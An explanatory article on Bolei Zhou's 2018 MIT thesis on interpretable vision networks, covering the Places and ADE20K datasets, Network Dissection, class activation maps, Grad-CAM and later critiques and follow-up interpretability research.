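# Bolei Zhou's MIT thesis "Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence" (2018)

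## What is the thesis, and what does it try to show?

*Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence* is the doctoral thesis that Bolei Zhou submitted to the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 May 2018. It is about computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with recognising what pictures and videos show. By 2018 the best programs for this task were neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs. They named objects and places accurately, but the people who built them could not easily explain how. Zhou looked inside these networks for components that respond to things with ordinary names, such as a lamp, a dog's head or a bus. He then developed ways to count those components and to use them to explain a network's decisions.

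Antonio Torralba supervised the work, and Aude Oliva and William Freeman also sat on the committee. Torralba and Oliva wrote an early paper on scene recognition in 2001, which Zhou remembers reading as a second-year undergraduate.

The thesis gathers Zhou's collaborative work from five years at MIT. Each of its six research chapters is based on one or more papers, all co-authored with Torralba. The chapter on Network Dissection, a method for automatically labelling a network's components, comes from joint work with David Bau, a colleague in the same group. Zhou's online CV marks the two as equal contributors to both the 2017 conference paper, which lists Bau first, and the journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), which lists Zhou first. The chapters do not follow the order in which the papers appeared, since the method for explaining predictions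 in chapter 6 dates from 2016, a year before Network Dissection in chapter 5.

### Networks, units and maps

Every network Zhou studied is a convolutional neural network (CNN). A CNN receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. Its first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, perhaps three by three. To apply a filter at one position in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is the filter's response at that position.

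A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right gives a large response over a vertical edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right. Over a blank wall, the products cancel and the response is zero. The network repeats the sum at every position with the same weights, so one filter can find that kind of edge anywhere in the picture. Reusing the weights also keeps their number small. In an example from course slides at Adam Mickiewicz University, 32 filters of this size need 896 weights for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, while 100 neurons that each connect to every pixel would need 1,228,900.

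Here, a *unit* is one such filter channel, though Zhou also uses the word for neurons in general. A unit's responses at all positions form a grid called its *activation map*, which shows at coarse resolution where the unit responded and how strongly.

The second layer applies its own filters to the first layer's activation maps, the third to the second's, and so on. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. A unit deep in the network therefore depends on a wide area of the image, although its own filter is small. A unit's *receptive field* is the region of the image that can affect its response at one position.

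Much of the thesis concerns AlexNet, a CNN that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2012. It has five convolutional layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units in Zhou's version. Activation maps have 55 by 55 positions in the first layer and 13 by 13 in the fifth. The receptive field is 19 pixels across after the first pooling step and 195 after the last, which is most of the width of the input. Two layers of 4,096 neurons each follow, with every neuron connected to the whole layer before it, and a final layer gives one score for each category.

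The network's weights start as random values. The training program repeatedly compares the network's scores with the correct label for each picture and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The label gives only the final answer, so a picture of a bedroom comes with the word "bedroom" but no indication that there is a bed in it.

CNNs remain a cornerstone of computer vision alongside vision transformers, a newer type of network, according to the chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

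### The question and the reasons for asking it

Critics call CNNs black boxes because a person can't tell from a trained network's millions of weights why it labelled a picture a kitchen. Zhou asks what explanatory factors a network learns when it is trained to recognise objects or scenes, and whether those factors mean anything to people. An explanatory factor is an element of the image that the network has separated from the rest because it helps with the task. For a bedroom, the factors could be a bed, a lamp and a curtain, or they could equally be patterns that have no name.

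Zhou expected the first because some networks had come close to human accuracy on standard tests, and he thought they had probably done so by separating such factors. At this stage of the thesis, this is a conjecture.

In chapter 4, Zhou argues that scenes are a better test than objects of what representation a network has learned. The parts most useful for recognising a face, for example, may be quite different from the eyes, nose and mouth, which people name because of what they do. Since the layout of a face hardly varies, many ways of dividing it would work about equally well, and it would be hard to tell which one a network had found. A scene consists of objects, which have names and can be arranged in many ways, such as with a lamp to the left or right of a bed. If units in a scene network respond to beds and lamps, there is little doubt that the network has learned to represent objects.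 It cannot have learned them from the training labels, because those name only scenes.

Zhou's introduction gives practical reasons for making models interpretable. He cites safety in uses where mistakes are dangerous, such as self-driving cars and medical image diagnosis, and the social and moral consequences of unfair or biased models. He argues that the lack of interpretability greatly limits where people can use complex models. Bau (2017), in *network dissection*, a post announcing the joint paper, gave a motive closer to engineering, that one must be able to measure something before one can improve it. The experiments in the thesis use everyday photographs and short videos, and none involves self-driving cars, medical scans or a test for bias.

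### Places: ten million photographs of scenes

Zhou needed a scene collection on the scale of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled object photographs, to compare a network trained on scenes with one trained on objects. SUN, the largest earlier scene collection, had 130,519 images in 397 categories, too few to train a CNN from scratch.

Zhou and his co-authors took SUN's list of scene types and combined each name with 696 common adjectives ("messy kitchen", "misty coast"). They searched for these combinations on three image search engines. The adjectives brought in more pictures and more variety than the names alone would have. After discarding duplicates and small images, the team sent the rest to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

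Workers looked at one picture at a time and pressed a key to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether it showed a living room. In the first round the default answer was no, so the worker had to pick out the pictures that fit the category. Those went into a second round, where the default was yes and the worker had to pick out any that didn't fit. Every batch of 750 pictures included 60 with known answers, and the team kept only batches in which the worker got at least 90% of these right. In the third round the team used a machine-learning system to help sort pictures that had not fit any category. In the last round they merged categories that people could not tell apart. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016), an earlier account, gave 476 categories. The version in the thesis has 434, with 10,624,928 images.

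Size alone would not be enough. A hundred thousand photographs of one bedroom, to use Zhou's example, would teach a network very little about bedrooms. He therefore defined the diversity of a collection A relative to a collection B as

Div_B(A) = 1 − p( d(a₁, a₂) < d(b₁, b₂) ),

where a₁ and a₂ are random images of the same category from A, b₁ and b₂ are random images of that category from B, and d is how different two images look. A collection scores high if its random pairs are seldom the more alike. Human judges stood in for d. For each of 88 scene types that Places, ImageNet and SUN have in common, they looked at twelve pairs, four from each collection, and chose the most similar. They chose a SUN pair half the time, an ImageNet pair in 33% of trials and a Places pair in 17%. That gives Places a relative diversity of 0.83, against 0.67 for ImageNet and 0.50 for SUN; three equally varied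 collections would each score 0.67.

### ADE20K: every object outlined by one person

Places gives each picture a single label, but checking whether a unit responds to lamps also requires knowing where the lamps are in each picture. ADE20K marks where objects are in 22,210 images from Places, SUN and an older collection, LabelMe. It contains 434,826 outlined objects in 2,693 classes and 175,961 outlined parts in 476 classes. Parts can have their own parts. For example, a rim is part of a wheel, which is part of a car.

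A single expert annotator drew and named all of this. Zhou and his co-authors preferred one person to a crowd because they had no fixed list of names, and different people would have named the same things differently. The annotator added a name whenever a new kind of thing turned up.

To measure the annotator's consistency, the team had the annotator label 61 randomly chosen images again after six months. On average, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label both times. The other 17.6% was split almost evenly among differences in outlines (5.7%), differences in names (6.0%) and objects labeled in only one version (5.9%). A few images account for most of the naming differences, since the median image had only 0.3% of its pixels affected. In one bad case, the annotator labeled the same large area "snow" the first time and "ground" the second.

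Agreement between people was far lower. Two experienced outside annotators labelled 20 of the images, and their results differed from the expert's on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues published the same comparison in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016). These figures overstate the disagreement. For the better of the two outsiders, objects that he or she had not outlined account for 35.8 of the 58.5 points, and the expert marked 29 segments per image to the outsiders' 16. But different names account for another 14.9 points, more than twice the figure when the expert relabelled images. ADE20K is consistent largely because one person labelled it, using his or her own vocabulary.

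### What a network gains from scenes

Places let Zhou train the same network design, AlexNet, on two different sets of photographs. The ImageNet-CNN was trained on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 object categories, and the Places-CNN on 2.4 million photographs from 205 of the scene categories in Places. On new photographs from those 205 categories, the Places-CNN's first guess is right 50.0% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for random guessing.

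For comparison, Zhou fed scene photographs to the ImageNet-CNN without retraining it and recorded the activity of its last layer before the output. He then trained a linear classifier, which uses only weighted sums of those values, to identify the scene. Its accuracy was 40.8%. Features learned from objects therefore carry a good deal of information about scenes, but less than features learned from scenes.

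Part of that gap may come from quantity, because the linear classifier trained on about a million scene photographs and the Places-CNN on more than twice as many. In a fairer comparison, Zhou froze both networks and trained the same kind of linear classifier on each network's features, using the same small sets of labelled pictures. On SUN397, a test with 397 scene types, the Places features scored 54.3% and the ImageNet features 42.6%. On Caltech256, a test of object recognition, the ImageNet features did better, with 67.0% against 45.3% for Places, although the ImageNet-CNN had trained on fewer photographs. The two networks have the same design but learned different things, so a systematic difference between their units probably comes from the pictures they trained on.

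### The argument, chapter by chapter

Zhou's case runs in six steps, and most of them pass something on to a later one.

1. **Chapter 2** provides Places. Zhou trains scene networks on it, which he can set beside object networks of the same design in chapters 4 and 5.
2. **Chapter 3** provides ADE20K. Its outlined objects and parts go into Broden, the larger set of labelled images that Zhou and Bau use in chapter 5 to score units.
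3. **In chapter 4** people look at the image regions to which each unit responds most strongly and write down what the regions have in common. Many units in the scene network turn out to respond to objects, and the written descriptions become the yardstick for automatic labels.
4. **In chapter 5** Network Dissection takes over the labelling, by comparing each unit's activation map with the outlines in Broden. Human raters judge the automatic labels alongside the handwritten ones. Zhou and Bau can then survey many networks at little cost.
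5. **In chapter 6** Zhou adds up the activation maps of a layer's units, giving each unit the weight it has in the network's score for one category. The result, a class activation map, highlights the parts of the picture that raised that score.
6. **In chapter 7** he carries the approach over to video, with a network that compares small ordered sets of frames, and looks for the frames on which its decision rests.

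## Do units in a vision network detect things that people can name?

Before looking at single units, Zhou tested which parts of a picture his scene network, Places-CNN, needed to classify it. He took photographs that the network classified correctly and removed pieces one at a time until it got the scene wrong. At each step he took out the piece whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least. In one version a program cut the picture into regions, and in the other the pieces were objects that people had outlined in the SUN collection. What remained was roughly the least the network needed. For bedrooms, it included the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. For bookstores, it included the bookcase in 96% of cases.

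So the network's scores depend heavily on objects. But this doesn't show whether the network represents a bed with one unit or with many together.

### Naming units by hand

Finding out what a unit detects requires knowing which part of the picture it responds to. In theory, a unit in pool5 (the pooled output of the fifth convolutional layer) has a receptive field 195 pixels across. Zhou measured how much of that field matters in practice. From about 200,000 photographs, he picked the ones that activated a unit most strongly. He made about 5,000 copies of each, with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels covering a different spot in every copy. A large change in the unit's response meant that the covered spot mattered. He mapped these changes for each photograph, centred the maps on the point of strongest response, and averaged them. For pool5 units in the Places-CNN, the region that mattered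 was about 72 pixels wide.

Zhou then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the 60 pictures that activated a unit most, cropped to the regions where it responded. The workers described in their own words what the regions had in common and marked any that didn't fit. Zhou called the share of pictures that fit the unit's precision. The workers also assigned their description to one of six levels, from simple colours to whole scenes. One pool5 unit got the label "lamps" with a precision of 84%, while another got "shrubs" with 54%. Zhou kept the units with a precision above 75%, around 60% of the units in each layer.

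Units in the early layers mostly responded to colours and simple patterns, and units that responded to objects became common in the later layers. In pool5 of the Places-CNN, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. The ImageNet-CNN, trained on a collection with many animal categories, had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs. The main claim of *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), which first reported these experiments, is that object detectors emerge even more in the scene network than in the ImageNet-CNN.

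Zhou concludes that, to a large extent, training on scenes produced units for the objects that best tell scenes apart. For each object, he counted the scene categories for which it was the most informative object. The correlation between this count and the number of units that responded to the object was 0.84. The correlation between how often an object appears in SUN and its number of units was lower, at 0.54.

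Zhou reports that 115 of the 256 pool5 units detected no object. He suggests that learning may have been incomplete, or that these units represent scenes by textures or parts. He doesn't rule out that the network uses other representations alongside objects.

### Network Dissection, step by step

Labelling by hand is slow, and free-form descriptions are hard to compare between networks. Network Dissection replaces the workers with Broden, a set of over 60,000 images that merges ADE20K with four other labelled collections and covers 1,197 concepts. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method treats each unit as if it were built only to outline one of these concepts, and scores how well it does so.

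1. Run every Broden image through the network and store the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's response exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture, filling in values between the grid points, and keep the pixels at or above the threshold. Call this region M.
4. For each concept, with labelled region L, compute the intersection over union across the images: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|. The sums include only images that have labels of the same type, such as objects or textures.
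5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.
6. Count the different labels in the layer. This is the number of unique detectors, so six lamp units add only one.

Suppose lamps cover 10,000 pixels in the images and a unit also highlights 10,000 pixels, of which 800 fall on lamps. The union is 10,000 + 10,000 − 800 = 19,200 pixels, and the IoU is 800 / 19,200, or about 0.042. The unit qualifies as a lamp detector, even though 92% of the pixels it highlights are not on lamps and it misses 92% of the lamp pixels.

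A cut-off of 0.04 is well above chance, although it sounds very lax. If the highlighted 0.5% of pixels were placed at random, they would cover about 0.5% of any concept, and the IoU could not exceed about 0.005. Highlighting so few pixels also limits how high the score can go. A concept that fills 5% of the picture could reach only about 0.1, even if every highlighted pixel fell on it. An IoU of 0.04 therefore shows a real association between unit and concept, but not that the unit finds the concept reliably. Zhou reports that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

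Human raters then checked the labels by looking at 15 pictures for each unit, with the strongest regions highlighted, and judging whether a phrase described most of them. In conv5, the fifth convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a handwritten description that raters had confirmed. For those 194, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. So about 138 units, or 54% of the layer, had an automatic label that raters accepted. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of automatic labels, compared with 82% of human ones. Bau attributes this to Broden, which has too few colours and textures to describe most of the units there.

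### Which networks have more detectors

Zhou and Bau used an automatic method to compare many networks. Among designs trained on labelled pictures, ResNet had detectors for the most distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper designs usually did better, but wider layers also raise the raw counts, and the last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet and 2,048 in ResNet-152. When Bau and Zhou tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units and simplified the layers after it, the network had many more detectors and nearly the same accuracy. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

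Training on Places produced more detectors than training on ImageNet. Zhou attributes this to scenes containing many objects, which makes object detectors more useful in a scene network.

He also tested self-supervised networks, which learn from the pictures or videos themselves instead of from human labels. For example, a network might learn to put shuffled pieces of an image in order, or to predict the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour.

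### The rotation test

All this assumes that single units are a sensible thing to label, but they may not be special. The 256 responses of conv5 at one position define a point in a 256-dimensional space, and each unit is one axis of that space. If most directions in the space matched something people can name, it would be unremarkable that the axes did too.

Zhou and Bau tested this by rotating the axes at random. For example, with two units, if A responds to lamps and B to beds, a 45-degree rotation replaces them with (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. The first responds to both lamps and beds, and the second to the difference between A and B. Neither is a good lamp detector, but their sum and difference, each divided by √2, give back A and B exactly.

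The same holds in 256 dimensions. If f(x) is the layer's output for an image x, g is the rest of the network and Q is the rotation, the rotated output is r = Qf(x). A network that computes g(Qᵀr) undoes the rotation first, so it gives exactly the same answers as the original. The rotation therefore destroys no information, but it removed 80% of the unique detectors in the Places-trained AlexNet. The IoU of the best match for "car" fell from 0.16 to 0.06, and for "tree" from 0.10 to 0.02. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. Rotation also removed detectors from a network trained on ImageNet.

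Single units in these networks therefore match nameable concepts better than random mixtures of units do, which means the concepts are axis-aligned to some degree. It also follows that we can't infer how nameable a network's units are from its accuracy. Bau's experiment with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales each unit's responses during training, also supports this. The technique raised AlexNet's accuracy on scenes from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and Zhou suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

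The test does not show that single units are the best directions to read. A random direction mixes all 256 units, so it is a weak comparison. If the network represented "lamp" by a particular blend of five units, a random rotation would scramble that blend too, and the count would still fall.

### The earlier finding, and the trouble with top images

Bau wrote at the time that the result "contradicts prevailing wisdom". That view came from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found no distinction between single high-level units and random combinations of them. For each unit or combination, they looked at the pictures that produced the strongest responses and judged by eye whether the pictures had something in common.

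An example in the thesis partly explains the disagreement by showing that a direction can look meaningful in its few strongest pictures but match the concept poorly elsewhere. After rotation, the top pictures for the best "head" mixture still looked highly consistent, but its IoU over all of Broden was 0.02, against 0.09 for the best single unit.

That argument also counts against chapter 4, where workers saw only the top 60 pictures. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a unit from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so by Zhou's precision measure it is an excellent butterfly detector. But the unit did not respond to 72 of the 1,241 monarch butterflies in the test set. With the threshold set to best separate butterflies from the rest, over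 99% of the pictures above it showed something else.

The last figure is a stricter test than it seems, because fewer than 0.2% of the 721,536 pictures show monarchs. Even if only 1% of the other pictures passed the threshold, they would outnumber the monarch pictures by more than five to one.

Gale and colleagues also examined three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus", each from a different network. All three responded more to buses than to other things on average, but none reached a precision of 75% and one had a precision of zero. This test differs somewhat from Network Dissection's, since ImageNet gives each picture one label and a bus in the background of another category's picture counts as an error. Still, "detector" is a generous word for a unit with an IoU just above 0.04. Gale and colleagues call the choice of word a matter of terminology, and they accept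 that some units respond to features weakly associated with an object category.

Broden's vocabulary of 1,197 concepts is another limit. If a unit responds to something that people could easily name but that isn't in the vocabulary, it scores as if it had no meaning. Zhou acknowledges this and proposes adding more concepts, which would help, but it would not address the assumption that each concept has its own unit.

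### Concepts spread over several units

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested that assumption in *Net2Vec*. For each of the 682 Broden concepts that have outlines, they trained a set of weights that combines the thresholded maps of all the units in a layer. They compared this combination with the best single unit on held-out pictures. In AlexNet's conv5, the combination did at least as well for 75.7% of the concepts, and for 88.1% when the task was only to decide whether a concept was present in the picture.

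A combination of units can always put all its weight on one unit, so it should rarely do worse than a single unit, and the size of its gain is more informative than how often it wins. Most of its losses came from concepts with few training examples or very small objects. Combinations did two to four times as well as single units in networks trained on labels, and five to six times as well in self-supervised networks. Zhou may therefore have found few detectors in self-supervised networks partly because those networks spread some concepts across several units. Performance at outlining objects peaked with about 16 units.

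Fong and Vedaldi also found that different concepts can share a unit. One conv5 unit seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals, and it helped to identify sheep, horses and cows. But they found that, for 82% of concepts in conv5, the units that did better alone tended to get larger weights in the combination. This fits the rotation test well. Single units represent a concept better than random mixtures of units do, and a mixture trained to detect the concept represents it better still.

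Some units respond to things with no obvious connection. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) generated pictures that strongly activate units in AlexNet's later layers, and one was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes as a network encoding more features than it has independent axes. The features then have to lie along directions that partly overlap, and the network's nonlinear steps limit the interference. If that is right, many units have no single correct label, however good the labelling method.

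*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a later study by Zhou and Bau's group, notes that Network Dissection depends on nameable units emerging during training, and says that how to train better separated networks is an open problem.

### Learned directions in newer networks

Most recent work looks for better directions in an already trained network. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In its simplest form, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the reconstruction and z holds the strength of each direction. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second encourages the use of few directions at a time. Each learned direction is called a feature, and nobody names the features in advance.

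*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares features learned by sparse autoencoders with the original neurons of CLIP, a model that learns from pictures paired with text. It scores each neuron or feature by how similar the pictures that activate it are to one another. In a late layer, the best original neuron scored 0.01. With the same number of learned features as neurons, the best feature scored 0.66 or 0.83, depending on the type of autoencoder. In a study with 1,000 questions, people judged which of two sets of pictures was more focused, and they agreed with the score 79% of the time.

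The gap probably exaggerates the difference. The score rescales each neuron's responses to between 0 and 1, so if a neuron responds to most pictures, almost all of them count towards its average similarity, which must then be low. CLIP's image network here is also a vision transformer, not a CNN, so the result doesn't show how Zhou's conv5 units would compare. But it is evidence that single neurons are a poor place to look for concepts in a widely used type of model.

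Learned features are not always easy for people to understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed participants pictures that activate a feature, then asked them to click where it would respond in a new picture or to describe it in words. They tested features from six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 answers from 377 people. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a model trained on labelled pictures scored 86 and DINOv2, a self-supervised model of similar size, scored 71. But participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features.

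The advantage of training on labels matches what Zhou found in 2018, although the networks and the measure are different. Bau had earlier found that networks with more object detectors tended to be more accurate on a test of recognising actions, but Colin and colleagues found no link between how understandable a model's features were and how well it performed on other tasks. Features that responded in a compact region were easier to understand. Colin and colleagues also object that Network Dissection equates matching a listed concept with being understandable to people.

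Automatic labelling has also moved on from fixed lists. A common approach is to show the pictures that activate a feature most strongly to a model that handles both images and text, and ask it for a description. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that these pictures may fail to explain features that don't respond in one particular place. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead proposes activating the feature inside the image network and having the language model explain it from the effect. The resulting label depends on what the feature does to the model's output, unlike a Network Dissection label, which is based only on which pixels lie under a unit's strongest responses.

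## Can those units explain a particular prediction?

A Network Dissection label describes what a unit responds to, but a unit can respond to lamps without affecting the network's prediction. To explain why a network called one photograph a bedroom, Zhou used class activation mapping to connect the units' responses to the score for "bedroom". He and his co-authors first described the method in the 2015 preprint *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, and the 2016 conference version is the basis for chapter 6.

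### From a score back to the picture

In AlexNet's last layers, every neuron mixes responses from all over the picture, so it is hard to trace a category's score back to a particular part of the picture. Zhou replaced these layers with global average pooling (GAP), which averages each unit's activation map over all positions to give one number. A single layer of weights then turns these numbers into a score for each category.

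Let f_k(x, y) be the response of unit k at position (x, y), and let w_k^c be the weight of unit k in the score for category c. Zhou's equations use totals instead of averages, which only changes the scale, and leave out a constant term. The score is

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c Σ_(x,y) f_k(x, y).

The order of the two sums makes no difference. Adding over units first gives

S_c = Σ_(x,y) M_c(x, y), where M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y).

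M_c is the class activation map (CAM) for category c. It has one value for each position, and the values add up to the score. Enlarging it to the size of the photograph gives a heat map.

Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and a grid of four positions. In the score for "bedroom", A has a weight of 2 and B a weight of 3.

| Position | Response of A | Response of B | Map for "bedroom" (2A + 3B) |
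|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 18 |

The network computes the score from the totals, as 2 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 18. The map divides the same 18 points among the four positions.

Now suppose that for "dining room" A has a weight of −1 and B again has a weight of 3. The score is 0, and the map has 6 at the top left, −4 at the bottom left and −1 at each position on the right. A photograph therefore has a different map for each category. In one of Zhou's examples, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part of a building, while the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

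The division is exact only for positions in the last convolutional layer. Each position there has a wide receptive field, so the pixels under a hot spot aren't necessarily the ones that caused the response.

### Finding objects without training on boxes

Zhou tested the maps on ImageNet's localisation task, in which a program gets five guesses to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. His networks had been trained only on category names, not on boxes. To get a box from a map, he kept the parts above 20% of the map's highest value and drew a box around the largest connected region.

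Zhou's best network, a version of GoogLeNet with GAP, had an error rate of 42.9% on the test photographs, compared with 46.4% for an older technique that traces the score back to individual pixels. He then reduced his error rate to 37.1% with a rule for choosing boxes. The rule divides the five guesses among only three categories, with a tight and a loose box for each of the top two and a loose box for the third. AlexNet trained on boxes was close, at 34.2%, but it is a weaker network than GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet trained on boxes had an error rate of 26.7%, and Zhou acknowledges that there was still a long way to go.

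He adopted the rule because it improved results on validation photographs, and measuring that improvement requires boxes. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), Choe, Oh and colleagues criticise the whole field for tuning its methods on labels that the task is supposed to do without. When they compared methods under a common protocol, the five most recent ones were not much better than CAM. None of them matched a simple baseline that was trained on the same few box labels the others used for tuning.

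Replacing the final layers also made the networks less accurate at naming objects. Zhou says accuracy usually fell by 1 to 2 percentage points, which roughly matches the results when a network has five guesses. With one guess, the error rate rose by 2.2 points for VGG, 3.1 for GoogLeNet and 8.5 for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet reduced its increase to 2.3 points.

The maps were useful even when the boxes made from them were rough. On a test with 200 species of birds, Zhou used the maps to crop each photograph to the bird, and accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.8%. Cropping with boxes drawn by people gave 70.5%. His automatic boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 with the bird's true box in only 41.0% of the pictures.

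Locating an object is also only an indirect test of an explanation. Zhou's map for a hen, for example, highlights mainly the head. If the network relies on the head, the map is a good explanation, but a box drawn from it will be too small.

### Grad-CAM and the sanity checks

CAM works only if the network has a pooling layer just before its output, so people often have to rebuild and retrain a network before they can explain it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this requirement. They measure how much the score would change if a unit's response at one position changed slightly, which is the gradient, and average it over all Z positions:

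α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_(x,y) ∂S_c / ∂f_k(x, y).

This number replaces the weight w_k^c, and the final map keeps only positive values. In the example above, raising A's response by 1 at any position raises the score for "bedroom" by 2. The average gradient is therefore 2, the same as A's weight, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM. In a network with more complicated final layers, the gradients vary from picture to picture, and the map's values need not add up to the score.

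On an unmodified VGG network, Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM did on the retrained version. Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether the maps reflect what the network uses, by covering patches of each picture and recording how the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the map was low for both methods, at 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. The maps therefore seem to be only a rough guide to which patches matter, although some disagreement is expected because a picture with a covered patch is unlike the ones the network trained on.

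Even a rough guide can reveal a problem. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on image search results to distinguish doctors from nurses, and it scored 82% on test pictures. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, and accuracy rose to 90%.

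However, a heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

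Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation traces the score back to pixels and discards negative values along the way. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's to get finer detail. The maps from the failing methods resemble the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. On one of the similarity measures, however, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

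The user studies in *Grad-CAM* are hard to interpret because they tested Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps may barely depend on the trained weights. In one study, 54 online workers compared explanations from AlexNet and VGG for pictures that both networks had classified correctly. With Guided Grad-CAM, they rated VGG, the more accurate network, as more reliable by an average of 1.27 on a scale from −2 to 2. With Guided Backpropagation alone, the average was 1.00. The workers favoured the more accurate network, but it is unclear what they were responding to.

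*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on Guided Backpropagation. It uses pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label, so researchers know in advance what a good map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation passes the randomisation test on these pictures, so failing the test on one set of pictures doesn't rule a method out. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a map can depend on the trained weights and still highlight the wrong things. Researchers still use the test; for example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the heat maps of a new type of image classifier and reports that randomising the weights changes the maps substantially.

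### Naming the evidence

A heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. In chapter 5, Zhou breaks the score down by unit instead of by position. He multiplies each unit's total response by its weight, ranks the results, and looks up the Network Dissection labels of the top units.

Suppose Network Dissection has labelled unit A "bed" and unit B "lamp". A contributes 2 × 6 = 12 points to the score for "bedroom" and B contributes 3 × 2 = 6, so the bed unit supplies two thirds of the score and the lamp unit one third. But the lamp unit also adds 6 points to the score for "dining room", so it doesn't help separate the two categories. The entire 18-point difference comes from the bed unit, which adds 12 points to "bedroom" and subtracts 6 from "dining room", but ranking the units only by their contributions to the winning category would not show this.

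Zhou tried the method on photographs of everyday actions. He trained a linear classifier on the pooled responses of a ResNet that had learned to recognise scenes, so his explanations apply to this classifier, not to the network's own output. For one photograph that the classifier correctly labelled "gardening", the top units were detectors for plants, grass, people, flowers and pots. The classifier labelled another gardening photograph "cutting vegetables", and the second-ranked unit, a table detector, had responded to the ground. That is a plausible reason for the mistake, but Zhou didn't switch the unit off to see whether the label would change.

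The method also depends on single units having good labels, and many don't. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, replaced the units with learned directions. For each of 660 objects and parts in Broden, they trained a linear classifier to detect the concept from all the units' responses at one position. The classifier's weights, after rescaling, give a direction q for that concept. They then approximated the network's weights for a category, such as "living room", as a sum of concept directions:

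w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + s_nq_n + r.

Zhou and his colleagues added concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that left the smallest remainder r, and allowed only positive coefficients s. Multiplying each term by the units' pooled responses splits the score into a contribution from each named concept and an unexplained remainder. Each part has its own heat map, and the heat maps add up to the CAM.

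When the network labelled a picture "topiary garden", the concept "hedge" contributed 21% of the score, "palm" 8% and "tail" 7%, and 46% remained unexplained. The method can also reveal odd reasons behind a correct answer. VGG correctly identified a crosswalk, but the concept "airplane" contributed to its score.

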